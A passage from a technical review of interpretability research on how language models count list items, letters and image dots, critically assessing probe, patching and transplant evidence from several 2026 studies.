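To test whether the model relies on the commas, Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma. The probability of the correct number fell by 0.26 for lists of three identical fruits, by 0.83 for five, and by almost 1 for six or more. The drops were at least as large for most lists of different fruits. If the model counted commas at the end, treating each as one more item, the replacement should have done little harm, because each vector would still represent a comma. The answer therefore depends on differences between the commas' activations, which would exist if the commas held successive counts.

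Qwen2.5 can evidently count identical words without commas too, but irregular separators disrupt its counting. With the question placed before the list, removing all the commas from lists of identical fruits raised its accuracy from 92% to 100%, while Llama 3's fell from 94% to 25%. Replacing only some of the commas with other separators lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy to 8%. With different fruits, its accuracy without commas was 76%.

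### Carrying a count into another list

The first row of the table of predictions corresponds to an experiment that Hasani and colleagues call continued counting. They moved the last $k$ items of a source list into the first $k$ places of a target list and let the model process the rest. If the counter continues from the source, the answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k .$$

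They summarise the results with a causal influence score. Let $\tilde r$ be the predicted answer, $r'$ the model's original answer, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after the patch. The score is

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac12\big[P^*(\tilde r) - P(\tilde r) + P(r') - P^*(r')\big].$$

Half of the score therefore rewards a patch for damaging the original answer, whatever replaces it. In Qwen2.5, moving a single item gives a score of 0.23, although the predicted answer has a probability of 0.00. The probabilities of the predicted answer are easier to interpret:

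| Items moved | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, list first | Llama 3, list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

For two or three items with the question first, this is good evidence for a counter that continues from the patched items. (The last row slightly flatters the hypothesis. If the source has exactly three items, the predicted answer is the same as the original one, and this seems to apply to about 28% of the pairs.)

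Hasani and colleagues conclude that the counter is memoryless and updates only from the most recent count. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the patched items are at the start of the list, with no unpatched items before them. A model that computed each new count from all the earlier items' counts would behave the same way. The failure with a single item also suggests that one vector isn't enough to set the counter.

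When the end of one list replaces the end of another, the effect depends on which list is longer. If the source list is longer, the answer tends towards its count, as it should if the model reads the last item. But if the last item of a three-item list replaces the last item of an eight-item list, the answer tends towards 7, the highest count left on any item, rather than 3. Hasani and colleagues infer that the model keeps running counts and selects the largest in a late step. With the question first, their rule predicts Qwen2.5's answers with a probability of 0.59 for one swapped item and 0.91 for two, compared with 0.28 and 0.66 for Llama 3. The results may be weaker for one item partly because the swap leaves the last comma in place, and that comma already carries an 8.

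The counters also depend on the type of fruit. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, CountScope reads 4 from the last apple, not 6 or 9. So the vector doesn't simply encode the item's place in the list. To answer how many apples there are, a model with this counter would still have to add 2 and 4 later. But the counter usually continues without a reset after a single intervening item, so many mixed lists wouldn't require this addition.

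### Editing the count in longer lists

Dai and Fan studied longer lists of identical items in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They had the models answer without writing out any reasoning first, and examined the layers about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, as well as the last layer.

At the final prompt token, regression probes recovered the count in every tested layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.999 on counts they weren't trained on. The typical error ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items and grew two- to sixfold from the earliest tested layer to the last. At each model's best layer, rounding the prediction gave the right integer 69% to 96% of the time. On lists too long for a model to count reliably, the prediction in the earliest tested layer still rose with the true count, but more slowly. In the last layer, the prediction fell as the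 true count rose.

Dai and Fan then edited the final token's vector so that the probe read other counts, and the answer stayed the same at almost every tested layer of every model. In one model, changing the reading by twenty counts in the last layer moved the vector by 57% of the distance between real vectors for those counts, so the edits weren't too small to matter. But replacing the whole last-layer vector with one from another list transferred the first token of that list's answer in all 20 trials per model. The probe's direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two such vectors, and the output depends on the rest.

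This is a clear case of researchers being able to decode a count at a position where the model doesn't use it, but it isn't evidence against a running count at the items. In the earlier layers, the model can also retrieve the number from the list again after an edit to the final token.

### Shifting the count at every item

Dai and Fan next edited the vectors at the items themselves. Attention at each item covers only the text up to that item, so one run on a long list gives the vector of item $i$ for every shorter list with the same opening. They found the subspace in which these vectors vary most along the list. At every item $i$ from a chosen point onwards, they replaced the part of the vector in this subspace with the corresponding part from item $i + \delta$, for shifts $\delta$ from $-8$ to $8$. They then measured how much the answer changed per unit of $\delta$. If the answer depended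 entirely on the shifted quantity, the result would be 1.

| Model | Layers in the model | Edited layer | Change in answer per unit | Random direction | Final token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 11 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gemma-4-26b | 30 | 14 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 52 | 12 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
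| llama-3.3-70b | 80 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, the answer partly follows the shift. For example, raising the count by 4 in gpt-oss-20b raises the answer by about 1.7 on average. If the models only gathered match decisions late, the shift shouldn't change the answer, because every item remains an apple whatever its count. The control is less clean for gemma-4-26b than for the others, since a random shift of the same size moved its answer almost half as far in the opposite direction.

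The edit works only in the middle layers of the network. It has no effect in the earliest tested layer, presumably because later layers recompute the count from the tokens. It also has no effect in the last layers, because the model has already moved the answer to the final token. In the middle layers, the model reads something from the items that grows along the list. When the items are identical, this could be either the count or the item's position. The subspace is broad enough to include position, since it contains between 64% and nearly all of the variance among the items' vectors.

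### Transplanting the last few items

Dai and Fan's transplant experiment is a harder test of whether the count continues. Suppose the recipient list has 30 items and the donor list has 24. From some layer upwards, the researchers replace the vectors of the recipient's last few items with those of the donor's last items. They keep the recipient's text and the original vectors of all its earlier items. Then they add five items that were in neither list and ask for the count. A model that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer $24 + 5 = 29$, while one that recounts the whole list should answer $30 + 5 = 35$.

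| Model | Items transplanted | From layer | Exactly the donor's count plus the new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 8 | 10 of 13 |
| gemma-4-26b | 12 | 8 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8–12 | 5 | 7 of 18 |

In control runs on gpt-oss-20b, writing the recipient's own vectors back changed none of the 13 answers, and writing in vectors from a donor with the same count changed none of 8. When the vectors came from an earlier point in the donor list, the models continued from the count at that point. The result therefore depends on the count the vectors carry rather than the length of the donor list.

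Gemma-4-26b was exact in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than the recipient's own, and off by one or more items in the eleven where it was higher. Results also improved when padding moved the recipient's items closer to the donor's positions.

Transplanting one, two or four items had no effect in gpt-oss-20b, so the running count is evidently not in a single vector passed from each item to the next. At later items, the model seems to recover the count from a window of about eight items. Hasani and colleagues saw an effect after transplanting only two or three items, but they left no earlier items in place that could contradict the transplanted ones.

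The same method also works, less reliably, on a task without counting. In gemma-4-26b, Dai and Fan transplanted vectors from a text in which objects swap places. The locations the model reported moved towards those in the donor text in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% when Dai and Fan wrote back the recipient's own vectors. The window may therefore be a general way of carrying a changing state forward.

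### Count and length in mixed lists

Most of these experiments use lists in which count and length are equal. In Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, the separate probe directions for the count $k$ and the length $L$ are nearly at right angles. To see what this means, suppose the vector were

$$\mathbf h = k\,\mathbf u + L\,\mathbf v$$

with $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ at right angles. Adding a distractor would then change $L$ and leave the reading along $\mathbf u$ as it was. A probe that had learned only the length couldn't do this, so the models do represent something about matches in addition to the length.

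This result shows that a probe can decode the count, but not that the models use it to answer. Dai and Fan didn't shift the count alone in mixed lists and check whether the answer changed with it. In three of the six models, the probe found the exact count more often than the model answered correctly. The shift and transplant experiments did change answers, but they used lists of identical items, where the count equals the length, so they can't separate the two. Editing along the count direction in mixed lists would test whether the count itself affects the answer.

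### Counting dots in an image

In models that also take images, the items are regions of a picture. A vision encoder turns the picture into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts black dots on a white canvas. The model counts correctly in 76% of images with one to ten dots.

For activation patching, they made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They patched one group of tokens at a time from one image into the other and measured how often the answer changed to the first image's count. Patching the image tokens was enough to change the answer up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, their influence dropped sharply, while the influence of the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. The question tokens had little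 influence at any layer. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same shift from the image tokens to the last prompt token, but the older LLaVA-1.5 didn't.

They then patched single attention heads and found that 43 of 784 affected the answer enough to pass their threshold. To interpret a head, they applied a version of the logit lens to its output, with a correction trained for the whole layer. They distinguish four kinds of heads.

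| Kind | Layers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding heads | mostly 1 | attend to the objects; outputs suggest colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing heads | mostly 18–24 | attend to the image and bring information about number into the text positions |
| Counting aggregation heads | late, the three strongest in 26 | attend mostly to text; outputs often match the model's answer |
| Awareness heads | 23 and 26 | one gives "1" if any object is present, the other mixes numbers with words such as "difficult" |

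The evidence for these roles is uneven. Patching supports the importance of the routing and aggregation heads, but none of the twenty most important heads is in layer 1, so the evidence for the grounding heads is mainly their attention and decoded outputs. The results also don't establish that the "aggregation" heads aggregate, because a head in layer 26 whose output matches the answer could be adding up partial counts or only copying a number that earlier layers computed. The categories also overlap, since Che and colleagues describe the difficulty head as one of the best aggregation heads.

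The late handover resembles late gathering, but the experiment doesn't test for a running count because it patches all the image tokens together. Hasani and colleagues used CountScope to examine single regions. In images, the last object usually carries the total, but nearby objects and the empty background also carry it. On a ten-by-ten grid of patches, background patches gave the correct total a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the objects.

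A total found in the background may have come from the vision encoder rather than the language model, since the encoder lets every region of an image exchange information with every other. Che and colleagues argue that a linear probe can read the count from such simple images with over 99% accuracy even before the language model processes them. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which uses synthetic Go boards, reports that visual backbones represent quantity in a linearly separable form well beyond the training range. Images are therefore a poor place to look for a counter that advances item by item.

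### How far the evidence supports a running counter

For text, the best evidence for a running counter comes from prompts that ask the question before the list. Continued counting is much weaker when the list comes first, and a model that hasn't yet read the question might well delay counting. But the comparison is biased against the running counter, because a patch has less to change when the model is already unsure. A single-item list has no commas to move, so the supplement's figures for that case show the models without any patch. In those figures, Qwen2.5 gave its original answer an average probability of only 0.40 with the list first, compared with 1.00 with the question first.

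A chain that advances one item per layer can't fully explain how models count, although the order in which counts appear across layers seems to favour one. Hasani and colleagues found that the counts from 1 to 9 become readable one after another between about layers 5 and 16, and they conclude that larger counts need more depth. But gpt-oss-20b reliably counts at least 28 items, and a chain through its 24 layers could reach at most 25. In that model, a transplant starting at any layer from 2 to 8 carried the count forward in every trial used to choose the settings, and one starting at layer 9 or later never did. All the added items therefore seem to pick up the count at about the same depth, which fits parallel counts based on a window of earlier items better than a chain.

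The three models that didn't respond to the shift may gather matches late or use a route that the edit doesn't touch, as Grant and colleagues' small transformers did when they recomputed the count at each step. Or the edit may have missed the right layers, since Dai and Fan tested only four per model, which is one in twenty for llama-3.3-70b. The three models that responded have 24 to 36 layers, and the three that didn't have 40 to 80. We would expect this if the count could be edited only over a few layers, but with six models it could easily be a coincidence. The transplant results don't help to decide between these two explanations, because they come from the same three models that responded.

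## When the count is readable but the answer is wrong

Dai and Fan tested how far 205 language models could count by giving them increasingly long strings of identical items, such as a comma-separated row of the letter a, and asking how many items there were. A model's counting capacity is the length that best divides its mostly right answers on shorter strings from its mostly wrong answers on longer ones. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest measurable capacity was 627, although the tests could have gone up to 3,000.

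Models typically fail abruptly, with the share of exact answers falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to a tenth of the model's capacity. A model with a capacity of 50 items therefore goes from mostly right to mostly wrong within about five items. Claude Fable 5 made only a few isolated errors up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range. Newer models do only a little better. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold from the earliest to the latest release years, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

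Past its limit, most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors (32 of 47) were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers was still correct. It made the same error when Dai and Fan asked for the number in English words (31 of 62 errors) or as separate digits (42 of 58), so the error doesn't arise while the model is writing out the final answer.

### Explanations that start from the input

The usual explanations for counting errors place the problem early in the network, before a correct count exists. One concerns the tokenizer, and Ait Hou and colleagues cite Zhang, Cao and You's *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) for it. A token's index doesn't show which letters the word contains, and if an item is split into several tokens, the model has to regroup them before it can count. (Venkatesh cites the same paper as evidence that tokenization explains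 only a fraction of the errors.)

Another explanation is attention dilution. Suppose a head can give a relevant item a score at most 5 higher than any other token's. Among $n$ tokens, the item's weight is then at most

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1},$$

which is 0.94 for 10 tokens but only 0.13 for 1,000. On long inputs, irrelevant tokens therefore take up most of the attention even if the head singles out the right item.

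Barbero and colleagues describe a further problem in *Transformers need glasses!*, the collapse of representations of repeated tokens. Suppose a head averages evenly over 20 tokens of instructions and $n$ copies of "apple". One more copy moves the average by

$$\frac{20}{(20+n)(21+n)}$$

of the distance between the vector for "apple" and the average instruction vector. This is 2.2% for 10 copies, 0.14% for 100 and 0.005% for 600. As in counting with a start token, neighbouring counts eventually round to the same value, and no later layer can then tell them apart.

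These explanations follow from the architecture, so they apply to every transformer however it was trained. They also explain why accepting longer inputs doesn't help a model count further. The collapse also predicts that models will fail to copy long runs of one token. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such runs exactly, and both could do so only up to a few hundred items. But both could copy longer runs than they could count, so whatever limits copying takes effect at lengths too long to explain the counting limit.

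The abrupt drop in accuracy is also hard to explain by a signal that gradually fades into noise. If the noise is constant and normally distributed, the gap between neighbouring counts must shrink to a fifth of its size for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. If the gap is inversely proportional to the square of the list's length, the list must become 2.25 times as long for this to happen. In Dai and Fan's data, accuracy falls this far when the list becomes about 1.1 times as long. Rounding could produce a sharper cutoff, so this argument counts against gradual blurring but not against every form of collapse.

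Ait Hou and colleagues tested the tokenization explanation with their random strings, which have the most tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the number of tokens is not the main problem in list counting. The result is still consistent with collapse, because random strings differ from one another more than common words do and so should be easier to keep apart.

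Venkatesh looked for a problem in the attention patterns and found that the models spread their attention almost evenly over the list, both when every item was an apple and when one was a banana. This rules out a few items absorbing all the attention, but dilution is still possible because an even average loses the count.

The main problem for a purely architectural explanation is that capacity varies so much between models. Across 16 models and 11 list formats, Dai and Fan attribute 77% of the variation in log capacity to the model and 6% to the format. Models with similar architectures should have similar limits unless training matters a great deal.

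### Letter counts that fade before the answer

Four studies from 2026 argue that models often represent the right number internally but fail to output it. Datta and colleagues argue this for letter counting. They tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words that contain a given letter one, two or three times. Most of the models were right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

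Probes did much better. In Qwen2.5-3B, they recovered the number of letters in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the first layers, and the number in the whole word with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy was below 80% in every layer. So some information is lost between the word and the answer position. The probes also recovered the right count for words the model got wrong.

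Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts. In each layer, they measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by 9 percentage points, its MLP block by 8, and the previous layer's MLP block by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress the correct answer.

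The measure is too weak to support that conclusion. If both answers have a probability of 2% in a middle layer and the model ends with 50% for its wrong answer and 20% for the right one, the gap between them grows from 0 to 30 percentage points, even though the right answer has become ten times as likely. The gap has to be positive at the end for any prompt selected because the model gets it wrong. A block that always promotes "1" also improves the answer whenever the correct count is 1.

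Activation patching provides more direct evidence. When Datta and colleagues inserted one late head's activations from a clean prompt into a run on an altered one, the model's preference for the clean prompt's answer got 10% to 15% weaker instead of stronger. (They say this head is in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, but they number that layer 32, and the model has 36 layers.) They didn't test any repair, so we don't know whether the model would answer correctly without the late components.

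### A late block that writes a fixed number

Venkatesh tested lists of repeated words separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 for lists of 8 to 15 copies, and Llama-3.2-3B outputs 14 for ten copies. Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where these numbers first appear. In the smaller model, the top-ranked number entering layer 14 was 12. The attention heads left it at 12, and the MLP block changed it to 8. In each of the three models that fail this task, an MLP block 85% to 93% of the way through the network sets the final wrong number.

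Venkatesh describes this as overwriting a correctly encoded count, but the logit lens results only partly fit that description. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number entering layer 14 was 12 for every list length tested, so the block replaced one fixed wrong number with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number entering layer 26 was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, which is correct only for the 10-word list.

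Ablating the responsible block changes some answers but mostly doesn't restore the right one:

| Copies of "apple" | 1B model, intact | 1B model, block set to zero | 3B model, block set to zero | 3B model, block set to an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

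In the 1B model, the ablation corrects no wrong answers and makes the one correct answer wrong. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with its average over lists of different words gives the right number for 8, 9 and 11 copies. The average may push the answer towards 11, but it can't make the answers rise with the length of the list. The answers in the last column do rise with length, and they are never off by more than one, so some other part of the model must supply a rough count or length. This is better evidence than a probe would give that the 3B model still has a usable number, because the model's own output depends on that number.

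Separating the ten words with line breaks or vertical bars helps the 3B model as much as commas do, and with any of these separators the block in layer 26 favours the right number over the wrong one. None of these separators helped the 1B model. It did answer 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that only repeated words trigger the fixed answer. But this test used only lists of ten items, so a model that always answered 10 for repeated digits would give the same result.

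### Count directions and the output head

Another explanation is that the model never puts the count into a form the output head can use. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-8B, asking it to count the cats mentioned in passages that also mention other animals. A probe recovered the count almost perfectly, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the output head's rows for the digits, with an absolute cosine of 0.016 on average and at most 0.032 in any layer.

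Such low values are normal for directions that have nothing to do with each other. In $d$ dimensions, the absolute cosine between two random directions is on average about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

or 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Garcia's result therefore means that the count direction is unrelated to the digit rows, not that the model keeps them apart. Garcia replies that high dimension doesn't force directions to be unrelated, since a probe for the token the model is about to produce has a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows.

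The output head can use the count even when the cosine between its digit rows and the count direction is low. The count direction's contribution to a digit's logit is the length of that digit's row times the cosine times the size of the vector's component along the count direction. The digit rows have a length of about 1.5. With a cosine of 0.03 and a component of 50, the contribution is 2.25, which can raise the odds of one digit over another by a factor of about nine.

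Garcia's own results also show that accuracy can vary widely while the cosine stays low. On more natural prompts in chat format, the same model was right 88.7% of the time with an average cosine of 0.015. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from about 25% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still within the range that is supposed to explain the failure.

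Garcia tested two repairs. One retrains only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 parameters). The other uses LoRA to add small trainable corrections (7.67 million parameters) to the query and value matrices of the attention heads in all 36 layers.

| Qwen3-8B, counting animals | Only digits allowed | Any next token allowed | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
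| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

(The 60.3% comes from rows trained specifically to compete with all other tokens, and the 83.1% from training on a mix of three tasks. With training on animal counting alone, LoRA reached 94.5% to 97.0% in free generation.)

The 0.0% in free generation reflects a failure to write any digits. In a closer look at this setting, the model with retrained rows wrote none within its first eight tokens on any prompt. When Garcia let it generate only digits, it was right 59.2% of the time. The unrepaired model also never ranks a digit highest for the first token when any token is allowed, and in chat format it tends to begin with a marker that opens its written reasoning. A test that scores only the first token counts that marker as an error, though the model hasn't answered yet.

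Retraining the nine rows amounts to training a probe with one class per count and installing it in the output head. Its success confirms that the count can be at least partly decoded from the last vector, but doesn't show that the original rows caused the failure. LoRA, by contrast, changes how the model processes the text. After LoRA training, the $R^2$ of a probe at the last layer rose from 0.974 to 0.998. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, that would reduce the typical error from about 0.4 to 0.1, so the training may have made the internal count more accurate as well as improving how the model converts it into an answer.

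One of Garcia's comparisons is particularly hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation. LoRA on the MLP blocks reached 96.0% in free generation in a single training run, compared with 63.5% for LoRA on queries and values. Yet in the logit lens at the last layer, the correct digit ranked only 3,384th with the MLP version and 9th with the other. Evidently, the count does not have to move closer to the digit rows for the model to answer correctly.

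### Seven models with different errors

Ait Hou and colleagues gave all their models the same lists, so we can compare the models' errors directly. The table covers lists of common words. Its last two columns cover only the lists a model got wrong. They show how often a probe recovered the true count, and how often a probe trained on the model's answers recovered the wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Typical errors | True count recovered | Wrong answer recovered |
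|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 58% | nearby even numbers | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | nearby even numbers | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 89% | mostly too high | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | nearby even numbers | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 39% | even numbers, mostly too low | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 2-32B | 30% | a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11 | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 47% | too low | 96% | 76% |

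The pattern is clearest in Qwen 2.5-32B. In the main test, it was right on all lists of 10 common words, 5% of those with 11, 75% with 12, 25% with 13, 85% with 14 and none with 15. It usually answered 12 for lists of 11. None of the input-side explanations predicts that accuracy would rise when a list gets one item longer.

The preference for even numbers seems to come from training. Before instruction tuning, Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy on common words was already 47 percentage points higher for even lengths than for odd ones, across lengths from 10 to 15. Instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. In the 14B model, it grew from 22 to 53 points. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's public training data but didn't find an explanation for the numbers the model favours.

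The researchers also tried to repair the errors by multiplying the output of one late MLP block by −0.5. To avoid picking a layer that worked by chance, they chose it using half of the failures on odd lengths and measured its effect on the other half. The repair corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in the 14B model, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes similar errors. Earlier tests on eight failures each had suggested 75% for Qwen 2.5-32B and about 69% for Gemma. The much lower final figures suggest that testing a repair on a handful of selected cases can greatly overstate its effect.

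Even in Qwen, applying the repair to every list does more harm than good. In the 32B model, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict which models the repair would help, based on how strongly each model's wrong answers cluster on a few numbers. They predicted almost no effect for Mistral Small 24B, but the repair corrected 28% of its errors.

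### What the probes may have read

All four studies rely on probes for the claim that the model has the right count. Venkatesh's probes have the weakest basis, because the count equals the list's length in all thirteen prompts, so the probes could be reading length instead. When a banana replaced one of ten apples, Qwen2.5-3B's answer changed from 10 at only three of the ten possible positions. If a probe trained on repeated words also read 10 from these lists, that number would be the wrong answer, not a correct count that the model failed to output.

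Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, on prompts that ask about that letter. This gives the probes another advantage: unlike the model, they don't need the vector to specify which letter the question is about. If a vector contained the whole spelling of "distribution", the probe for i's could succeed even if the model had never singled out the i's. We could test this by using the same probe to predict the number of i's when the prompt asks about the t's. If it does equally well, it is reading the spelling rather than the answer to the question.

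Garcia's main probe gets even more help, since it takes the average of the vectors at all mentions of the animal in question. Choosing these positions supplies the match decisions, and averaging combines information that the model may never have brought together. For example, suppose the vectors at three cats contain the running counts 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, and for $n$ cats it is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2},$$

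so a linear probe can recover the total from the average, although most of the vectors it averages don't contain the total. The probe already has an $R^2$ of 0.977 at layer 0, where the model has had little opportunity to work out which animals the question is about and add them up. The result is possible if the model counts in parallel, but it is also what we'd expect if the probe does much of the work.

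Garcia answers this objection well with a second probe, which reads only the last token of the prompt at layer 2 and gave the right count after rounding in 96% of cases. This probe doesn't use the marked positions, and the prompts vary passage length and the number of other animals separately from the count. This is good evidence that the number of cats is present at the last token. But every question in these synthetic prompts is about cats, so the probe might read how often "cat" occurred regardless of the question. Asking about the dogs in the same passages would show whether the number the probe reads depends on the question.

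Ait Hou and colleagues ran controls that address some of these doubts. Their probe does far better than always guessing the most common count, which would be right for 11% to 26% of the errors, and it doesn't just read the answer the model is about to give. The contrast with the probe for the wrong answer is weaker in OLMo and Llama, whose errors fall on fewer numbers and are therefore easier to predict.

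These controls don't rule out that the probe is measuring the number of tokens, since the common words are one token each. Ait Hou and colleagues' methods include a test of transfer to other kinds of items for Qwen 2.5-32B. This test could settle the question, but they don't report its accuracy in the main text.

The probe's accuracy also depends little on whether the model answers correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it is 94% on correctly answered lists and 93% on the others, and for OLMo it is 98% and 95%. We would expect this if the model has an intact count and goes wrong only at the output, but also if the probe reads a token position that the model doesn't use for its answer. Dai and Fan's edits make the second explanation a serious possibility, because changing the readable number at the final token left their models' answers almost entirely unchanged.

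### Failed output and failed counting

The best evidence for failed output comes from Llama-3.2-3B with around ten repeated words. Changing the separator gives the right answer, and replacing the output of one late block gives answers that follow the list. Many of the errors in Garcia's experiments are also output failures, though rather ordinary ones, because the model doesn't begin its reply with a digit.

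Qwen's errors on odd lengths probably belong here too, since they depend on which number the model has to write. But an inexact count could also produce this pattern. If the number the model uses for its answer were uncertain by one, a learned preference for even numbers could decide between 11 and 12. Both the imprecise count and the biased output would then contribute to the error, even though the probe reads an exact number from the same vector.

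The errors on Dai and Fan's long lists look more like failed counting. Past a model's limit, they could not read the exact count at any of the places they tested. In the earliest layer tested, the probe's reading rose only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as it had below the limit in five models, and 0.06 times as fast in the sixth. At a rate of 0.4, ten more items raise the reading by four. If the count is missing, a better output head can't recover it. But Dai and Fan fitted these probes to shorter lists, so a probe trained on long lists might find more.

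Results on mixed lists also suggest a counting error in three of Dai and Fan's six models. In those three, the probe was exactly right no more often than the model's own answer, so there is no sign that the output is the weaker step. Qwen2.5-3B's failure to account for a single banana also looks like a counting error, unless a representation of the number 9 is found inside the model.

When models count letters, the count becomes harder to read between the word and the end of the prompt, and late layers then favour a fixed answer, but nobody has shown how much each step contributes to the errors. The cause of Llama-3.2-1B's errors is also unclear. Its count (or the list's length) is readable, but removing the block that writes the wrong number never produces the right one.

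Output failures also probably don't share a single mechanism. If late layers generally overwrote the correct number, the logit lens should recover it more often in the middle of the network than at the end. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that the correct number ranked above other numbers in 41.6% of cases at layer 26 and 38.6% at the last layer. This small drop suggests that overwriting is uncommon.

Qwen 2.5-32B often answers 12 for lists of 11 as well as lists of 12. Asking about the same lists without requiring a number as the answer could help show why. If the model has an exact count and only outputs the wrong number word, it should still be able to identify which of these lists have more than 11 items.

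## Counting with written intermediate steps

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to answer at once, so it had to count within a single pass through its layers. A model that writes before it answers can do part of the counting in text. Each token it writes enters the network at the first layer as input for the next one. If Qwen2.5-7B works out a subtotal in layer 22 of 28, only the few layers above can use it in the same pass. Once the subtotal is in the text, every layer can use it at every later position.

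The rule for a running count is still $c_i = c_{i-1} + m_i$, but $c_{i-1}$ can now come from the text, so the network's depth no longer limits how long the chain can be. The model only has to find the next item, decide whether it matches, and update a number it can read. The drawback is that it has to do this many times. If each step fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of getting through $N$ steps without an error is

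$$(1-\gamma)^N .$$

With a failure rate of 1%, this is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

### A list in groups

A model can also write one subtotal per group of items, which takes fewer steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test this on lists of one repeated word. ("System 2" is a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking.) They use vertical bars to split each list into groups and ask the model to write the size of every group, then the sum. Each group is small enough to count directly, with 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for two stronger commercial models. They also test the models with only the bars, with only the written steps, and with neither.

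| Model | Items | Neither | Steps only | Bars only | Bars and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21–30 | 54% | 46% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of these models, only the combination works well. Llama 3 gains little from it at 21 to 30 items, but at 31 to 40 its accuracy rises from 2% to 38%. Bars alone often lower accuracy. On lists of 11 to 30 items with bars alone, 44% of Llama 3's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's equal the size of the largest group. This fits the same researchers' earlier finding that models tend to answer with the highest count left on any item.

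The two exceptions do well with bars alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is trained for mathematics, may add the group sizes internally. Gemini 2.5 Pro may reason before it replies even without being prompted for steps.

The comparison between "steps only" and "bars and steps" isn't quite fair. The prompt with bars includes an instruction to write one number per group, while the prompt without them includes only an instruction to count step by step and a format for the final answer. Some of the difference in results may come from the more specific instruction. Asking for a subtotal after every seven items in a list without bars would be a better control.

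### How the group counts reach the sum

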